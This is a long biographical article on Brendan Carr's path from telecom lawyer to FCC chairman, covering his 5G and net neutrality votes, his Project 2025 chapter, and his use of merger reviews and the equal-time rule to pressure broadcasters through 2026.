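# Brendan Carr's career, from telecom lawyer to FCC chairman

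## Legal training, private practice and FCC staff work, to 2017

Brendan Carr (born 1979) is an American communications lawyer and Republican official who has chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) since 20 January 2025. The FCC regulates broadcasting, telephone, cable and satellite service in the United States, along with some internet services. Carr joined its staff in 2012, became its general counsel in 2017 and took a seat as one of its five commissioners later that year. Unlike most FCC chairs, he has become a household name, mostly by pressuring television networks whose coverage or comedy displeased President Trump. An executive order of December 2025 also gave him a role in the administration's campaign against state laws on artificial intelligence. Scola (2026), in *How Brendan Carr Became MAGA’s Media Watchdog*, found Washington's telecom lawyers puzzled by all this,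 because they had long known him as a mild technical specialist.

### The agency and its powers

Congress created the FCC in the Communications Act of 1934, and the agency has only the powers that the act and its amendments give it. Five commissioners run the agency, and the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. By law they are a mix of Republicans and Democrats, according to the National Catholic Register's *Brendan Carr, CUA Law Graduate, Tapped to Lead Federal Communications Commission*; no more than three may belong to one party. The president designates one commissioner as chair.

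The FCC chair has one vote, like every other commissioner, but also decides what the commission votes on, so a chair with a majority can change the rules. Carr told senators in written answers that an ordinary commissioner cannot start a rulemaking, because only the chair can circulate a proposal. His answers appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination to the Federal Communications Commission* (2019), the printed record of his 2017 confirmation hearing. An ordinary commissioner can still dissent and give speeches.

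Much of the FCC's power over broadcasters comes from the public-interest standard. Stations use public airwaves under licence, and the FCC may grant, renew or transfer a licence only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. Most broadcast mergers involve a transfer of licences, so the standard also gives the agency a say over them. Congress has never defined the phrase, as Scola points out, and for most of its history the FCC largely did not interfere with what stations chose to air. The First Amendment protects most of that content, and the Communications Act forbids the agency to censor. But the standard is vague enough to give a determined chair a good deal of discretion, and a company with a merger pending has reason to avoid a dispute with the agency even if it would win in court.

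How much the FCC can demand of a company also depends on which part of the Communications Act covers its service. Title II covers telecommunications services, such as ordinary telephone calls. Companies that sell them must, like utilities, serve all comers, charge just and reasonable rates, and not discriminate unreasonably between customers. Title I covers "information services", which store, process or retrieve data for the user. It contains no such list of duties, so the FCC can regulate these services only lightly. Lawyers have argued for years about which title should cover broadband. In 2015 a Democratic majority at the FCC put it under Title II to give a firm legal basis to net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking, slowing or favouring lawful traffic. By the summer of 2017 a Republican chairman had proposed to move it back to Title I.

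Preemption is the displacement of state or local law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but an agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The Supreme Court held the FCC to that rule in 1986, in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, after the agency had tried to override the states on an accounting question that affected in-state telephone rates. Some grants of power are explicit, such as Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC set aside state and local rules that prohibit telecommunications service. Without an explicit grant, the agency has to find authority elsewhere in the statute or leave state law in place.

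### Law school and Wiley Rein

Carr earned a bachelor's degree in government from Georgetown University in 2001, having transferred there after his first year at James Madison University. Bloomberg Government's *How a Deep State Bureaucrat Became Trump’s ‘Fake News’ Enforcer* (2026) reports that a group of Georgetown alumni who constantly saw him in the news found that none of them remembered him from campus. His transfer may help explain this.

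He spent the following year as a paralegal at the law firm Venable, Baetjer, Howard & Civiletti. Bob Beizer, a prominent communications lawyer and an old colleague of Carr's father, reportedly steered him towards the telecommunications programme at the Catholic University of America's law school in Washington. Carr told senators in 2017 that he had gone to law school specifically to study telecommunications law. According to Scola, Carr later told Bloomberg Businessweek that his main ambition had been a comfortable and lucrative legal job. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since telecommunications law in Washington pays well.

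Carr graduated magna cum laude in 2005 with a certificate in communications law. In the questionnaire he filed with the Senate in 2017, he listed three student placements in the field. He spent the summer of 2003 in the FCC division that enforces radio frequency rules and that autumn in the office of Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy. In early 2004, he interned with the House subcommittee that handles communications and the internet.

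In September 2005 Carr joined Wiley Rein, a Washington firm with a very large communications practice, and he stayed until the middle of 2012 apart from one year away. He researched and drafted briefs in appeals from FCC orders. In these appeals, a company or trade group asks a federal court to set aside an FCC order, usually arguing that the agency exceeded its statutory power or failed to justify its decision. He also advised clients on how to comply with the Communications Act. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form he gave to a House committee in 2018, Carr wrote that he had also worked on "complex litigation involving the First Amendment and the Communications Act". His official biographies do not name any individual cases.

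From August 2008 to July 2009, Carr clerked for Judge Dennis Shedd of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. An appellate clerk researches the law and helps the judge prepare opinions. Carr later said the job showed him how judges make decisions and sparked his interest in public service, though he returned to Wiley Rein for nearly three more years before acting on that interest.

Carr's early publications give a better idea of his interests than his job titles do. The first on his list is a 2006 trade-magazine article, "How Federal Preemption Helps Tower Owners". In 2010 and 2011 he co-wrote client notes on the FCC's net neutrality rules. A 2012 note covered a court ruling that upheld the agency's "shot clock", a set of deadlines for cities and counties to decide on applications for wireless towers. Carr was therefore writing about federal limits on local government, for readers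 who wanted towers built, a decade before he could vote on those limits as a commissioner.

Carr's testimony caused a small controversy in 2017 because it did not name his former clients, companies he was about to regulate. It mentioned only a law firm where he could gain broad experience. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Nominee’s Failure to Identify Industry Clients Unlikely to Delay Brendan Carr* (2017) reported that his clients had included AT&T and Verizon, as well as USTelecom and CTIA, the main trade associations for wireline and wireless carriers.

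The complaint was fair but modest. Carr's questionnaire named Wiley Rein and the practice groups he had worked in, which made it fairly clear what kind of clients he had represented. But it didn't list them, and on possible conflicts of interest it referred the committee to an ethics agreement. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, told Broadband Breakfast in 2017 that the matter would not delay the vote. It was common for carriers' lawyers to become their regulators, and Verizon had also been a client of Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman. When Carr came up for another term in 2023, the committee's form asked about efforts to influence law or policy and requested clients' names, but only for the previous ten years, and he had left private practice before then.

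### Inside the FCC

Carr joined the FCC in June 2012, under a Democratic administration, after applying for an ordinary civil-service post in the general counsel's office. He advised the bureaus that handle wireless service, public safety and international matters. His work included advising them on the FCC's legal authority to pursue its goals on competition and on spectrum, the limited range of radio frequencies that phones, broadcasters and satellites share.

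In February 2014 he moved to the office of Pai, then a commissioner in the Republican minority, and covered the same subjects there for almost three years. A commissioner's legal adviser typically analyses draft decisions and recommends how to vote on them. Joel Thayer, a former law clerk in the office, described Carr to Scola as "very much a spectrum nerd".

The evidence on how partisan Carr was in these years is mixed. Colleagues did not think him especially ideological, and Tom Wheeler, the Democrat who chaired the FCC under President Obama, used to have lunch with him to talk about telecom policy after leaving the agency. Carr had been a member of the Federalist Society, the conservative legal network, since 2007, but in ten years he reported only one political contribution of $500 or more, to Marco Rubio. But Nathan Leamer, who advised Pai once Pai became chairman, told Scola that he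 and Carr had bonded as "political animals", and that Carr wanted to turn an obscure agency into a real player in national politics. Leamer was speaking in 2026, and hindsight may have influenced his memory. Still, his account is first-hand, and it makes the change in Carr look less sudden than it does from outside.

Trump made Pai chairman in January 2017. Pai made Carr acting general counsel that month and general counsel in April. In the announcement of the acting appointment, as reported in TV Tech's *FCC Chairman Pai Appoints Acting General Counsel*, Pai called Carr "a lawyer's lawyer" and promised that the agency would act "consistent with the expressed will of Congress".

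The general counsel is the FCC's chief legal adviser and head ethics official. Carr supervised about 80 people in an office that reviews nearly every major action the agency takes. One division advises the commissioners and staff on what the law permits, and another defends the agency in federal court.

A case about prison phone rates from those months shows how Carr thought about the limits of the FCC's power. The agency had capped the price of phone calls from prisons, including in-state calls, and the providers had sued. After the change of administration, the FCC stopped defending the caps on in-state calls. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, demanded to know why and described women in prison who had to choose between buying tampons and calling their children.

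Carr did not dispute the harm and said there was no doubt that the market had failed. But he said the appeals court had put the FCC's orders on hold four times, and a majority of the commissioners no longer supported the agency's position. The FCC could either drop the case or defend whatever parts a majority would still back. It chose to defend those parts, and by Carr's account the court went on to uphold the agency's jurisdiction over interstate rates. He told Booker "I wish that we had the authority to do it" for calls within a state, but he thought Congress had not given the FCC that authority, a view Booker flatly disagreed with.

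Carr's reading was respectable. The Communications Act leaves most in-state telephone service to the states, and Congress later passed a law, signed in January 2023, that gave the FCC authority over these rates. His reading also suited a Republican majority that did not want the caps. As general counsel in 2017, Carr was on record that a serious problem does not by itself give the FCC power over a matter Congress has left to the states.

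### The 2017 nomination hearing

Trump nominated Carr to a vacant FCC seat on 29 June 2017, and the Senate Commerce Committee held his confirmation hearing on 19 July. FCC chairman Ajit Pai and Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democrat and former commissioner, appeared at the same hearing as nominees for new terms.

Nelson had two objections. First, the White House was asking the Senate to confirm Carr for two consecutive terms at once, the remainder of an unexpired term and the full five-year term after it. Nelson said this would give Carr the longest initial period of service of any FCC nominee. Second, Carr would serve alongside his current boss, Pai. Nelson could hardly recall another nominee in that position, and said former aides usually joined after their boss had left. He asked Carr to name one matter on which he had substantively disagreed with Pai.

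Carr said he had given Pai candid advice and that "Sometimes he took it, sometimes he didn't take it", but he declined to give details because he had been acting as Pai's lawyer and wanted to keep those discussions private. He promised to make his own decisions based on the facts and the record, and added that he was "not a shrinking violet". Nelson replied that this did not build confidence.

I<br>

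## Commissioner, 2017 to 2024, and the Project 2025 chapter

### Three confirmations

The Senate at first confirmed Carr for only one of the two terms Trump had requested. It approved him and Rosenworcel by voice vote on 3 August 2017 (Fortune, 2017), and he took office on 11 August. He filled the seat of Tom Wheeler, whose term had less than a year left (Kinney, 2017, *Trump nominates FCC general counsel for seat on the dais*).

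Confirmation to a full five-year term took another 17 months. The Commerce Committee approved Carr's nomination 14 to 13 in January 2018, and senators from both parties then held it up over rural subsidies. Republicans meanwhile delayed a Democratic nominee, Geoffrey Starks, because they wanted to pair the two votes, according to Next TV's *Senate Confirms Starks, Carr to FCC*. Carr kept his seat during the delay because the law lets commissioners stay on for a time after their terms expire. The Senate confirmed both men on 2 January 2019, with Carr's term running from 1 July 2018, according to the Congressional Record (2019).

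President Biden renominated Carr in 2023, although Carr had spent two years attacking his administration. By custom, the president lets the other party's Senate leader choose who fills the minority seats. The Senate confirmed Carr on 30 September 2023 to a five-year term backdated to 1 July (Congressional Record, 2023). Some opponents were content with the confirmation, including Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, a group that promotes broadband access. Schwartzman had helped tribes sue the FCC over its 5G policy, but in Next TV's *Starks, Carr Confirmed to New FCC Terms* he praised Carr's "collaboration on many issues, especially on spectrum matters".

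### 5G and the cities

Carr made wireless construction his specialty. Scola writes that he learned to climb communications towers and publicised his climbs under the tag #CarrTrips. 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, relies heavily on small cells, antennas often no bigger than a small backpack, which carriers fix to poles and lamp posts much closer together than traditional towers. A carrier that needs thousands of them also needs thousands of permits. The FCC addressed this permitting problem in two orders in 2018, which accounts of Carr's record often treat as one.

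The March order exempted most small cells from federal historic-preservation and environmental reviews, which had given tribes a chance to protect burial grounds and sacred places, including many outside tribal land. It also reduced the tribes' part in reviewing larger towers. Tribes and environmentalists sued. In *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians in Oklahoma v. Federal Communications Commission* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit threw out the small-cell exemption as arbitrary. The judges held that the FCC had not justified its confidence that the antennas posed little risk, given how many the carriers planned to build. They let the other changes stand. Carr told Courthouse News he was pleased, and a lawyer for the Seminole Tribe called the ruling an "important victory".

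The September order left tribal lands alone and dealt with states and cities. Its basis was Section 253 and a companion provision on wireless sites, Section 332, both of which forbid local rules that "have the effect of prohibiting" service. In *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018), the FCC read that phrase broadly. A local rule did not have to ban service; it was enough that it "materially inhibited" it. Three limits followed:

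- A city could charge only fees that roughly matched its reasonable costs and treated carriers alike. The FCC presumed that $500 per application and $270 a year were acceptable, figures the National Law Review (2020) gives.
- Rules on appearance had to be reasonable, objective and published in advance.
- A city had 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one that needed a new structure.

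When a city missed a deadline, the carrier still had to go to court, though it had a strong case for an order to issue the permits. Carr said local officials had talked him out of automatic approval.

The order clearly benefited the carriers, but Carr argued that everyone else would gain too, because the fees big cities charged left less money to spend on small towns. He said the order would save $2 billion and prompt $2.4 billion of new construction, 97% of it in rural and suburban areas. Those numbers came from a study submitted by Corning, which makes fibre-optic cable and so had an interest in the outcome.

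Rosenworcel supported the shorter deadlines but dissented from the rest, which she called "extraordinary federal overreach". She pointed out that no carrier had promised to spend more in rural areas, and that $2 billion was at most 1% of the investment 5G required. She also thought the order would disrupt deals that cities had already made, such as San Jose's agreements for 4,000 small cells and more than $500 million of private investment. She argued that Section 253 allows preemption only case by case, after notice and comment. The National Governors Association, the US Conference of Mayors and other state and local bodies also opposed the order.

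In August 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled mostly against the cities, upholding the fee limits and most of the rest but striking down some of the restrictions on local rules about appearance. Cal Cities' *Court Restores Local Discretion Over Design Standards Involving Small Cell Wireless Facilities* (2020) called the appearance ruling an important victory. Carr had found in Section 253 a grant of authority from Congress that reaches in-state service, which he had told Booker was missing for prison calls.

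It is harder to say whether the order did what Carr promised for rural areas. In his 2023 chapter for Project 2025, *Federal Communications Commission*, he wrote that US providers built over 46,000 cell sites in 2019, 65 times the 2016 level. But carriers were starting their 5G networks that year anyway, and a national total does not show where they built, so Rosenworcel's doubt about rural investment is still fair.

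### Net neutrality

In December 2017 Carr voted with Pai and Michael O'Rielly, the third Republican, to repeal the 2015 net neutrality rules and return broadband to Title I. The repeal also barred states from adopting their own rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down that blanket ban. The court reasoned that the FCC had disclaimed the power to regulate broadband under Title II, so it could not preempt state rules without another source of authority. California later enforced its own net neutrality law.

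When the Democrats moved to revive the federal rules in 2023, Carr (2023) replied in *Carr Opposes Plan for Government Control of the Internet* that the disasters opponents of repeal had predicted in 2017 never came. He wrote that speeds had risen and inflation-adjusted prices had fallen. This is decent evidence against the direst predictions, but much weaker evidence that repeal caused the improvement, since networks were getting faster before repeal and California's law covered a large part of the market afterwards.

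Carr also argued that Title II would allow price controls and discourage small rural providers from investing, while leaving the big platforms free to discriminate. Rosenworcel, then the chairwoman, answered that an essential household service needed oversight, and her order disclaimed rate setting. The FCC adopted the order 3–2 in April 2024. Carr spoke against it for more than half an hour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Year, New FCC Chair*.

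His legal argument proved the strongest. He had cited two of President Obama's former solicitors general, who predicted that the courts would strike down a Title II rule. The Sixth Circuit did so on 2 January 2025, holding that broadband is an information service under the Communications Act. For about two decades, courts had let the FCC choose either classification because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the Sixth Circuit read the statute for itself. The ruling was a win for Carr, but the agency he was about to lead could no longer count on courts deferring to its readings of the law.

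### China and TikTok

Carr's position on China had support from both parties. In 2019 the FCC unanimously refused China Mobile permission to offer service in the United States and barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. The commission was concerned that Beijing could order these companies to spy on American networks or disrupt them. Congress later funded a programme to "rip and replace" equipment already installed. In his Project 2025 chapter, Carr credited all this to the first Trump administration, along with the expulsion of China Telecom and China Unicom, but the FCC revoked those two companies' authorisations under Biden, in October 2021 and January 2022.

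Carr's campaign against TikTok was an early case of him using the prominence of his office on a matter outside its powers, since the FCC does not regulate apps. In June 2022, after press reports that staff in China had repeatedly gained access to American users' data, he wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google, arguing that TikTok broke their app stores' rules and asking them to remove it. The letter had no legal force, and neither company complied. He later called for a total ban. TikTok correctly replied that his agency had no jurisdiction over it, Scola notes, but the campaign won him admirers in Trump's movement.

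### The turn to the platforms

As late as 2019, Carr argued that government should keep out of speech. He wrote on Twitter that year that the FCC has no "roving mandate to police speech" in the name of the public interest. He also went on Tucker Carlson's Fox News show to rebut Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg's call for more regulation of social media.

His emphasis changed in 2020. That May, Twitter attached fact-checking labels to two posts in which Trump made false claims about postal voting. Carr returned to Carlson's show and accused the company of "political speech against the President". Within days, Trump signed an executive order on online censorship that required the Commerce Department to ask the FCC for new rules interpreting Section 230. Carr supported the order.

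Section 230 has two main protections. Under (c)(1), the law does not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Under (c)(2), a platform is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Courts have often applied (c)(1) to removals too, which lets a platform get a lawsuit dismissed without showing good faith. In July 2020 the Commerce Department petitioned the FCC to separate the two, so that (c)(1) would cover only what a platform leaves up and (c)(2) only what it takes down. Carr agreed with the proposal. It would give a user whose post had been removed a better chance of getting a case heard, though the user would still need to identify a law the platform had broken.

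O'Rielly was more doubtful. He gave a speech that July warning against government control of private speech, and days later Trump withdrew his nomination for another term. Pai said in October that he would start a rulemaking but left office without holding a vote.

The incident that set off the order makes Carr's new position hard to reconcile with his old one. Narrowing a legal immunity is not the same as policing speech, but Carr objected to the content of Twitter's labels, which were the company's own words and which Section 230 had never protected.

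After Biden took office, Carr became a regular critic of the administration on television and social media. In December 2023 he accused it of "regulatory harassment" of Elon Musk, citing the FCC's refusal to give Musk's satellite service, Starlink, a rural broadband subsidy. Musk's mother reposted him, and her repost drew nearly 16 million views, according to Scola.

### How Carr came to write for Project 2025

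Emails the FCC later released show how the chapter came about. On 9 September 2022 Nathan Leamer, Pai's former adviser, introduced Carr to Wesley Coopersmith, chief of staff to the Heritage Foundation's president. Coopersmith was working on "a cool project". Three days later Carr told his staff he would like to write a chapter on FCC priorities, "provided doing so clears ethics review".

Ellen Herr, an FCC ethics official, approved Carr's work on the chapter on 15 September. She found that it would not be political activity under the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' partisan work, because it was not aimed at the success of a candidate or party. She recommended that Carr write in his personal capacity and without his official title, though a biographical note could mention his job. He could not use non-public information, and his staff should not help write the chapter. Herr also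 cautioned that none of the contributors to the previous edition had been a serving official, so Carr might want to consider whether contributing as a current appointee of an independent agency was "the best course of action". He accepted on 30 September and told Heritage about the restriction on his title.

### What the chapter proposes

*Mandate for Leadership* came out in April 2023. Carr's chapter set four goals for the FCC: reining in Big Tech, protecting national security, promoting economic growth and making the agency more accountable. Scola calls the chapter "fairly pedestrian", which is true of most of it but not of the part on platforms.

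In his Project 2025 chapter, Carr proposed that the FCC issue an order adopting the 2020 reading of Section 230. He also wanted the order to revive distributor liability, the older rule under which a bookseller, for example, can be liable for material it knows to be unlawful. He argued that the FCC may interpret Section 230 because it is part of the Communications Act. Even if he is right, the order would have much less effect after *Loper Bright*, because courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation.

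Carr also wanted transparency rules that would require platforms to publish specific terms of service, follow them and let users appeal removals. He modeled these on an existing FCC rule that makes broadband providers disclose how they manage traffic. He named Section 230 and the Consolidated Reporting Act as possible sources of authority. Both seem weak, since the first mainly protects platforms and the second mainly requires the FCC to report to Congress.

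Carr wanted Congress to go further and bar large platforms from discriminating against core political viewpoints, much as a Texas law did. A federal appeals court had upheld that law in 2022, but the Supreme Court set the decision aside in July 2024 and wrote that platforms' curation of their feeds can be protected expression. Carr noted in the chapter that some of its contributors had raised a similar First Amendment objection.

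Carr and other contributors also disagreed about how to pay for the Universal Service Fund, which spends roughly $9 billion a year on rural networks, low-income households, schools and rural clinics. The money comes from a charge on telephone bills. Carr compared this arrangement to "taxing horseshoes to pay for highways" and wanted Congress to make the big technology companies contribute. Other contributors preferred that Congress fund the programmes, if at all, through ordinary appropriations, where they would compete with other spending.

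His China proposals were closer to the FCC's normal work. The agency keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that it considers a security risk, and will not approve new equipment from listed companies such as Huawei. Carr wanted more regular reviews of the list. He also wanted to stop regulated carriers from connecting their networks to insecure providers, because China Telecom was still serving American data centres through services that needed no licence. He proposed that the FCC publish the names of licence holders in which hostile governments own more than 10%. He left banning TikTok to the administration, and proposed using unspent pandemic funds to cover the $3 billion shortfall in the "rip and replace" programme.

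The chapter discusses artificial intelligence in only one paragraph, in the part on China. Carr wrote that the Chinese Communist Party wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use it for authoritarian control. He said American businesses were helping, "often unwittingly", by improving the datasets of companies beholden to the party and by giving Beijing access to powerful cloud computing. He called for a comprehensive plan to stop businesses from providing this help. He didn't say what the FCC should do, and the most obvious tool, export controls, belongs mainly to the Commerce Department. The chapter doesn't discuss AI rules inside the United States or state AI laws. No state had yet passed a broad AI law, and Carr's votes on AI in phone calls and political advertising came later.

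The economic proposals extended his work since 2017. He wanted a national spectrum strategy with a timetable for releasing airwaves, and faster approval of satellites. He also wanted the FCC to apply limits on fees and review times, like those in the 2018 order, to wired networks. He conceded that the agency had very little jurisdiction over construction on federal land, where other agencies would have to act. He proposed repealing many of the limits on media ownership and ending subsidies for networks where service was already good.

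Carr wanted lighter rules for carriers and broadcasters and heavier ones for platforms. He justified this by arguing that the platforms were abusing dominant positions that government had helped create. Robert Weissman, the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Washington Post that the plan was a "reckless compilation of ideological, pro-corporate proposals".

### The ethics complaint

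The chapter attracted little political attention until the 2024 campaign, when Democrats made Project 2025 a central issue. At a House hearing that July, Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan said the plan would eliminate expert agencies and concentrate power in the president. That was a reasonable criticism of the book as a whole, but Carr's chapter proposed neither change. It described the FCC as "an independent regulatory agency" and noted a general belief that courts would limit the president's power to remove commissioners. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, objected that Carr was using the project to campaign for the chairmanship.

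On 17 July 2024, sixteen House Democrats asked for an investigation. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman (2024), they argued that Project 2025 was a partisan effort to elect Trump and that Carr had misused his position by writing for it under his official title. The book calls him "FCC Commissioner Brendan Carr" in one place, but the chapter's byline gives only his name, and he had told Heritage not to use the title. Carr replied that he had sought the ethics office's advice beforehand and followed it.

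Government Executive's *Ethics office clears federal official for his Project 2025 involvement* (2024) reported that two federal offices cleared Carr that autumn. The Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act, decided that Project 2025 was not a partisan political group under the regulations. The Office of Government Ethics found "insufficient evidence" that he had misused his position, though the FCC agreed to change how its employees' titles appear in outside work. Both findings concerned the rules. They did not address the question Herr raised in 2022, which was whether a sitting commissioner ought to write such a chapter even if the rules allowed it, and which had been left to Carr.

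## Chairman from January 2025: deregulation, mergers and broadcasters

On 17 November 2024, less than two weeks after winning the election, Trump named Carr as the next FCC chairman and called him "a warrior for Free Speech". Scola writes that Elon Musk had reportedly lobbied for Carr during transition meetings at Mar-a-Lago. Carr already held a confirmed seat, so his promotion did not require a Senate vote. He took over on 20 January 2025.

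Carr lacked a majority at first. Rosenworcel's departure left the commission with two Republicans and two Democrats, and in June one commissioner from each party resigned. Only Carr and Anna Gomez, a Democrat, remained, one short of the three members the commission needs to vote. Later that month the Senate confirmed Olivia Trusty, a Republican, which gave Carr a 2–1 majority.

In the meantime he used powers a chair can exercise without a commission vote, such as opening investigations and directing the agency's staff. Within weeks he ordered an inquiry into sponsorship messages on NPR and PBS and revived a complaint, which Rosenworcel had dismissed, about ABC's moderation of the Trump–Harris debate. He also obtained the transcript of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris from CBS. Trump was suing CBS over its editing of the interview.

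### "Delete, Delete, Delete"

In March 2025 Carr invited the public to nominate FCC rules for repeal, under the title "Delete, Delete, Delete". An agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer the important ones and then vote. Carr's FCC skipped most of these steps for some repeals by issuing direct final rules. The agency publishes such a repeal as final, and it takes effect on a set date unless someone files a significant objection within a short period. If someone does, the agency is supposed to withdraw the repeal and start again using the normal process.

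The first batch of repeals, in July 2025, included rules few people will miss, such as those on telegraph service and telephone booths. But the agency could misuse the shortcut later, because it decides for itself which repeals are uncontroversial and which objections are significant. Techdirt's *Big Telecom, Robocallers, Love Brendan Carr’s Plan To Lobotomize The FCC* (2025) called the whole initiative an attack on consumer protection at the request of big companies.

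Some of Carr's other rollbacks fit that description better than the telegraph rules do. In July 2026 the FCC dropped a requirement that internet providers list their discretionary monthly fees. In August it abolished its long-term goal of gigabit download speeds, which Carr considered unfair to slower satellite and wireless services. He also delayed new limits on the price of prison phone calls. In October 2025 he and Trusty voted for higher limits than the FCC had set in 2024. Carr had told Senator Booker that the FCC lacked authority over in-state calls, but by October 2025 it had that authority.

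Much of this follows his chapter in *Mandate for Leadership*, as does his work on satellites, spectrum, Chinese equipment and media ownership. The platform proposals, the most distinctive part of the chapter, have made less progress. Carr began his chairmanship promising to take on a "censorship cartel" in Silicon Valley, but according to Scola he changed course when it became clear that Trump did not want to fight the big technology companies, many of which were by then seeking his favor. Carr remained interested in speech but now targeted broadcasters, which the FCC does regulate.

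### Mergers as leverage

In March 2025 Carr said he would block mergers by companies that kept diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. T-Mobile and Verizon each wrote to the FCC to say they were ending theirs, and the FCC soon approved a pending deal for each company. Geoffrey Starks, then a Democratic commissioner, said Carr's DEI investigations exceeded the agency's authority, but neither company had much reason to test that in court while it was waiting for a decision.

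The sale of Paramount shows how this worked with a news organisation. Skydance Media, a film company run by David Ellison, wanted to buy Paramount Global, the owner of CBS, for $8.4 billion. CBS owned local television stations, so the deal could not close until the FCC approved the transfer of their licences under the public-interest standard. The FCC had no authority over Paramount's film studio or cable channels.

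In early July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the Harris interview. Later that month Skydance promised the FCC that the new company would have no DEI programmes, reflect a range of viewpoints in its news and entertainment, and appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. The FCC approved the transfer on 24 July, with Gomez dissenting. Carr welcomed the promise of "more fact-based, objective, unbiased coverage" and said afterwards that the commitment on bias "made the difference".

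Critics suspected that the merger's approval depended partly on the settlement. Carr denied this and said the FCC "ran a standard review process", a position he repeated in November 2026, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Carr Defends GOP FCC Nominee, Paramount-Skydance Review*. There is no public proof of a bargain over the lawsuit, but Carr himself said that the promises on news coverage counted. Given the ban on censorship, the FCC could hardly have ordered CBS to change the balance of its reporting. Because Skydance volunteered to do so, there was no order to challenge. The company then chose as ombudsman a Republican donor whom Trump had once nominated as an ambassador.

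Carr went further for Nexstar, the largest owner of US television stations, which wanted to buy its rival Tegna. Congress has limited any one company's stations to reaching 39% of households, and the combined company would reach about 80%. In March 2026, with Trump's support, Carr waived the limit through a staff-level decision instead of a commission vote. That makes a legal challenge harder, because opponents generally have to ask the full commission to review a staff-level decision before they can go to an appeals court. Opponents were still fighting the merger in court in July.

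### Equal time and news distortion

Two older policies gave Carr grounds for complaint about what stations broadcast. One is the Communications Act's equal-time rule, which requires a station that gives airtime to a candidate to offer an equal opportunity to opponents for the same office who ask for it. Congress exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, documentaries and live coverage of news events, and the FCC had treated many talk shows as news interviews. The rule does not apply to YouTube videos.

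Under the news distortion policy, which the FCC created itself, the agency can act against a station that deliberately distorts a factual news report about a significant event. A complainant needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as testimony that a manager ordered staff to falsify a story. The policy does not cover opinions or honest mistakes, so very few complaints have succeeded.

### The Kimmel suspension

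Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist close to Trump, was shot dead on 10 September 2025. Five days later Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night comedy show on ABC, accused Trump's supporters of trying to portray the suspect as anything but one of their own. The remark infuriated many conservatives.

On 17 September Carr discussed the monologue on a podcast hosted by Benny Johnson, a conservative influencer. He mentioned "fines or license revocation" for local stations and said, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". He said companies could find ways to "take action, frankly, on Kimmel", or the FCC would have additional work to do. He also encouraged stations to stop carrying the show.

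Nexstar announced the same day that its ABC stations would not air Kimmel for the foreseeable future. It needed FCC approval for the Tegna purchase at the time, but denied that Carr's comments had influenced its decision. Hours later ABC suspended the show indefinitely. Sinclair, another large owner of ABC stations, also declined to air it.

Trump called Carr a "great American patriot". Democratic leaders in both houses of Congress called on him to resign, and some Republicans criticized him too. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee that oversees the FCC, compared Carr's words to a mafia threat and called them "dangerous as hell". Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky said Carr had no business weighing in. ABC brought Kimmel back the following week, and Nexstar and Sinclair resumed the show a few days later.

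Carr later said he had been talking about local stations' own decisions to drop the show, not about action by the FCC. Local stations may refuse a network programme, and Carr has long said he wants them to have more power against the networks. But his explanation fits only part of what he said, because he had also mentioned fines and licence revocation, which are FCC actions.

### Talk shows and candidates in 2026

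In January 2026 the FCC issued guidance warning that daytime and late-night talk shows could not assume they were exempt from the equal time rule. Carr said the guidance would not apply to talk radio, where conservative hosts dominate. The statute covers both radio and television. Terry and Ugland criticised the difference in treatment in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (2026).

The guidance soon affected bookings. In February Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS's lawyers had stopped him from airing an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. CBS said it had given legal guidance but had not prohibited the interview. Carr dismissed the accusation of censorship as a "hoax", and people close to him told Scola that he had never called the network's lawyers. Talarico posted the interview online and raised $2.5 million in a day. Although the FCC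 had taken no formal action, Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said "the threat is all you need to change their behavior."

That month the FCC also opened an investigation of *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, which had interviewed Talarico too. The FCC had ruled in 2002 that *The View* qualified as a news programme, and in May ABC asked the agency to confirm this. By July the public had filed more than 77,000 comments, most of them supporting ABC by the network's count (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). ABC argued that the First Amendment "does not permit the government to sit in an editor's chair". TechFreedom, the Authors Guild and others told the FCC that its "veneer of legal process" was nearly invisible (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *First Amendment Watchdogs Blast FCC Over 'The View' Investigation*).

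Carr has a reasonable point that a comedy or chat show is an odd sort of news interview, and a new FCC majority may revisit old rulings. But under a strict reading, a show that books one candidate may owe time to every opponent who asks, including minor ones, and the easiest way to comply is to book nobody. Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that The View had been cutting candidate appearances since February. ABC's lawyers later said it had stopped hosting candidates in the months before the November elections, and that Kimmel had put his interview with Talarico, who won his race, on YouTube instead of on television.

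### The Iran war warning and the Disney licences

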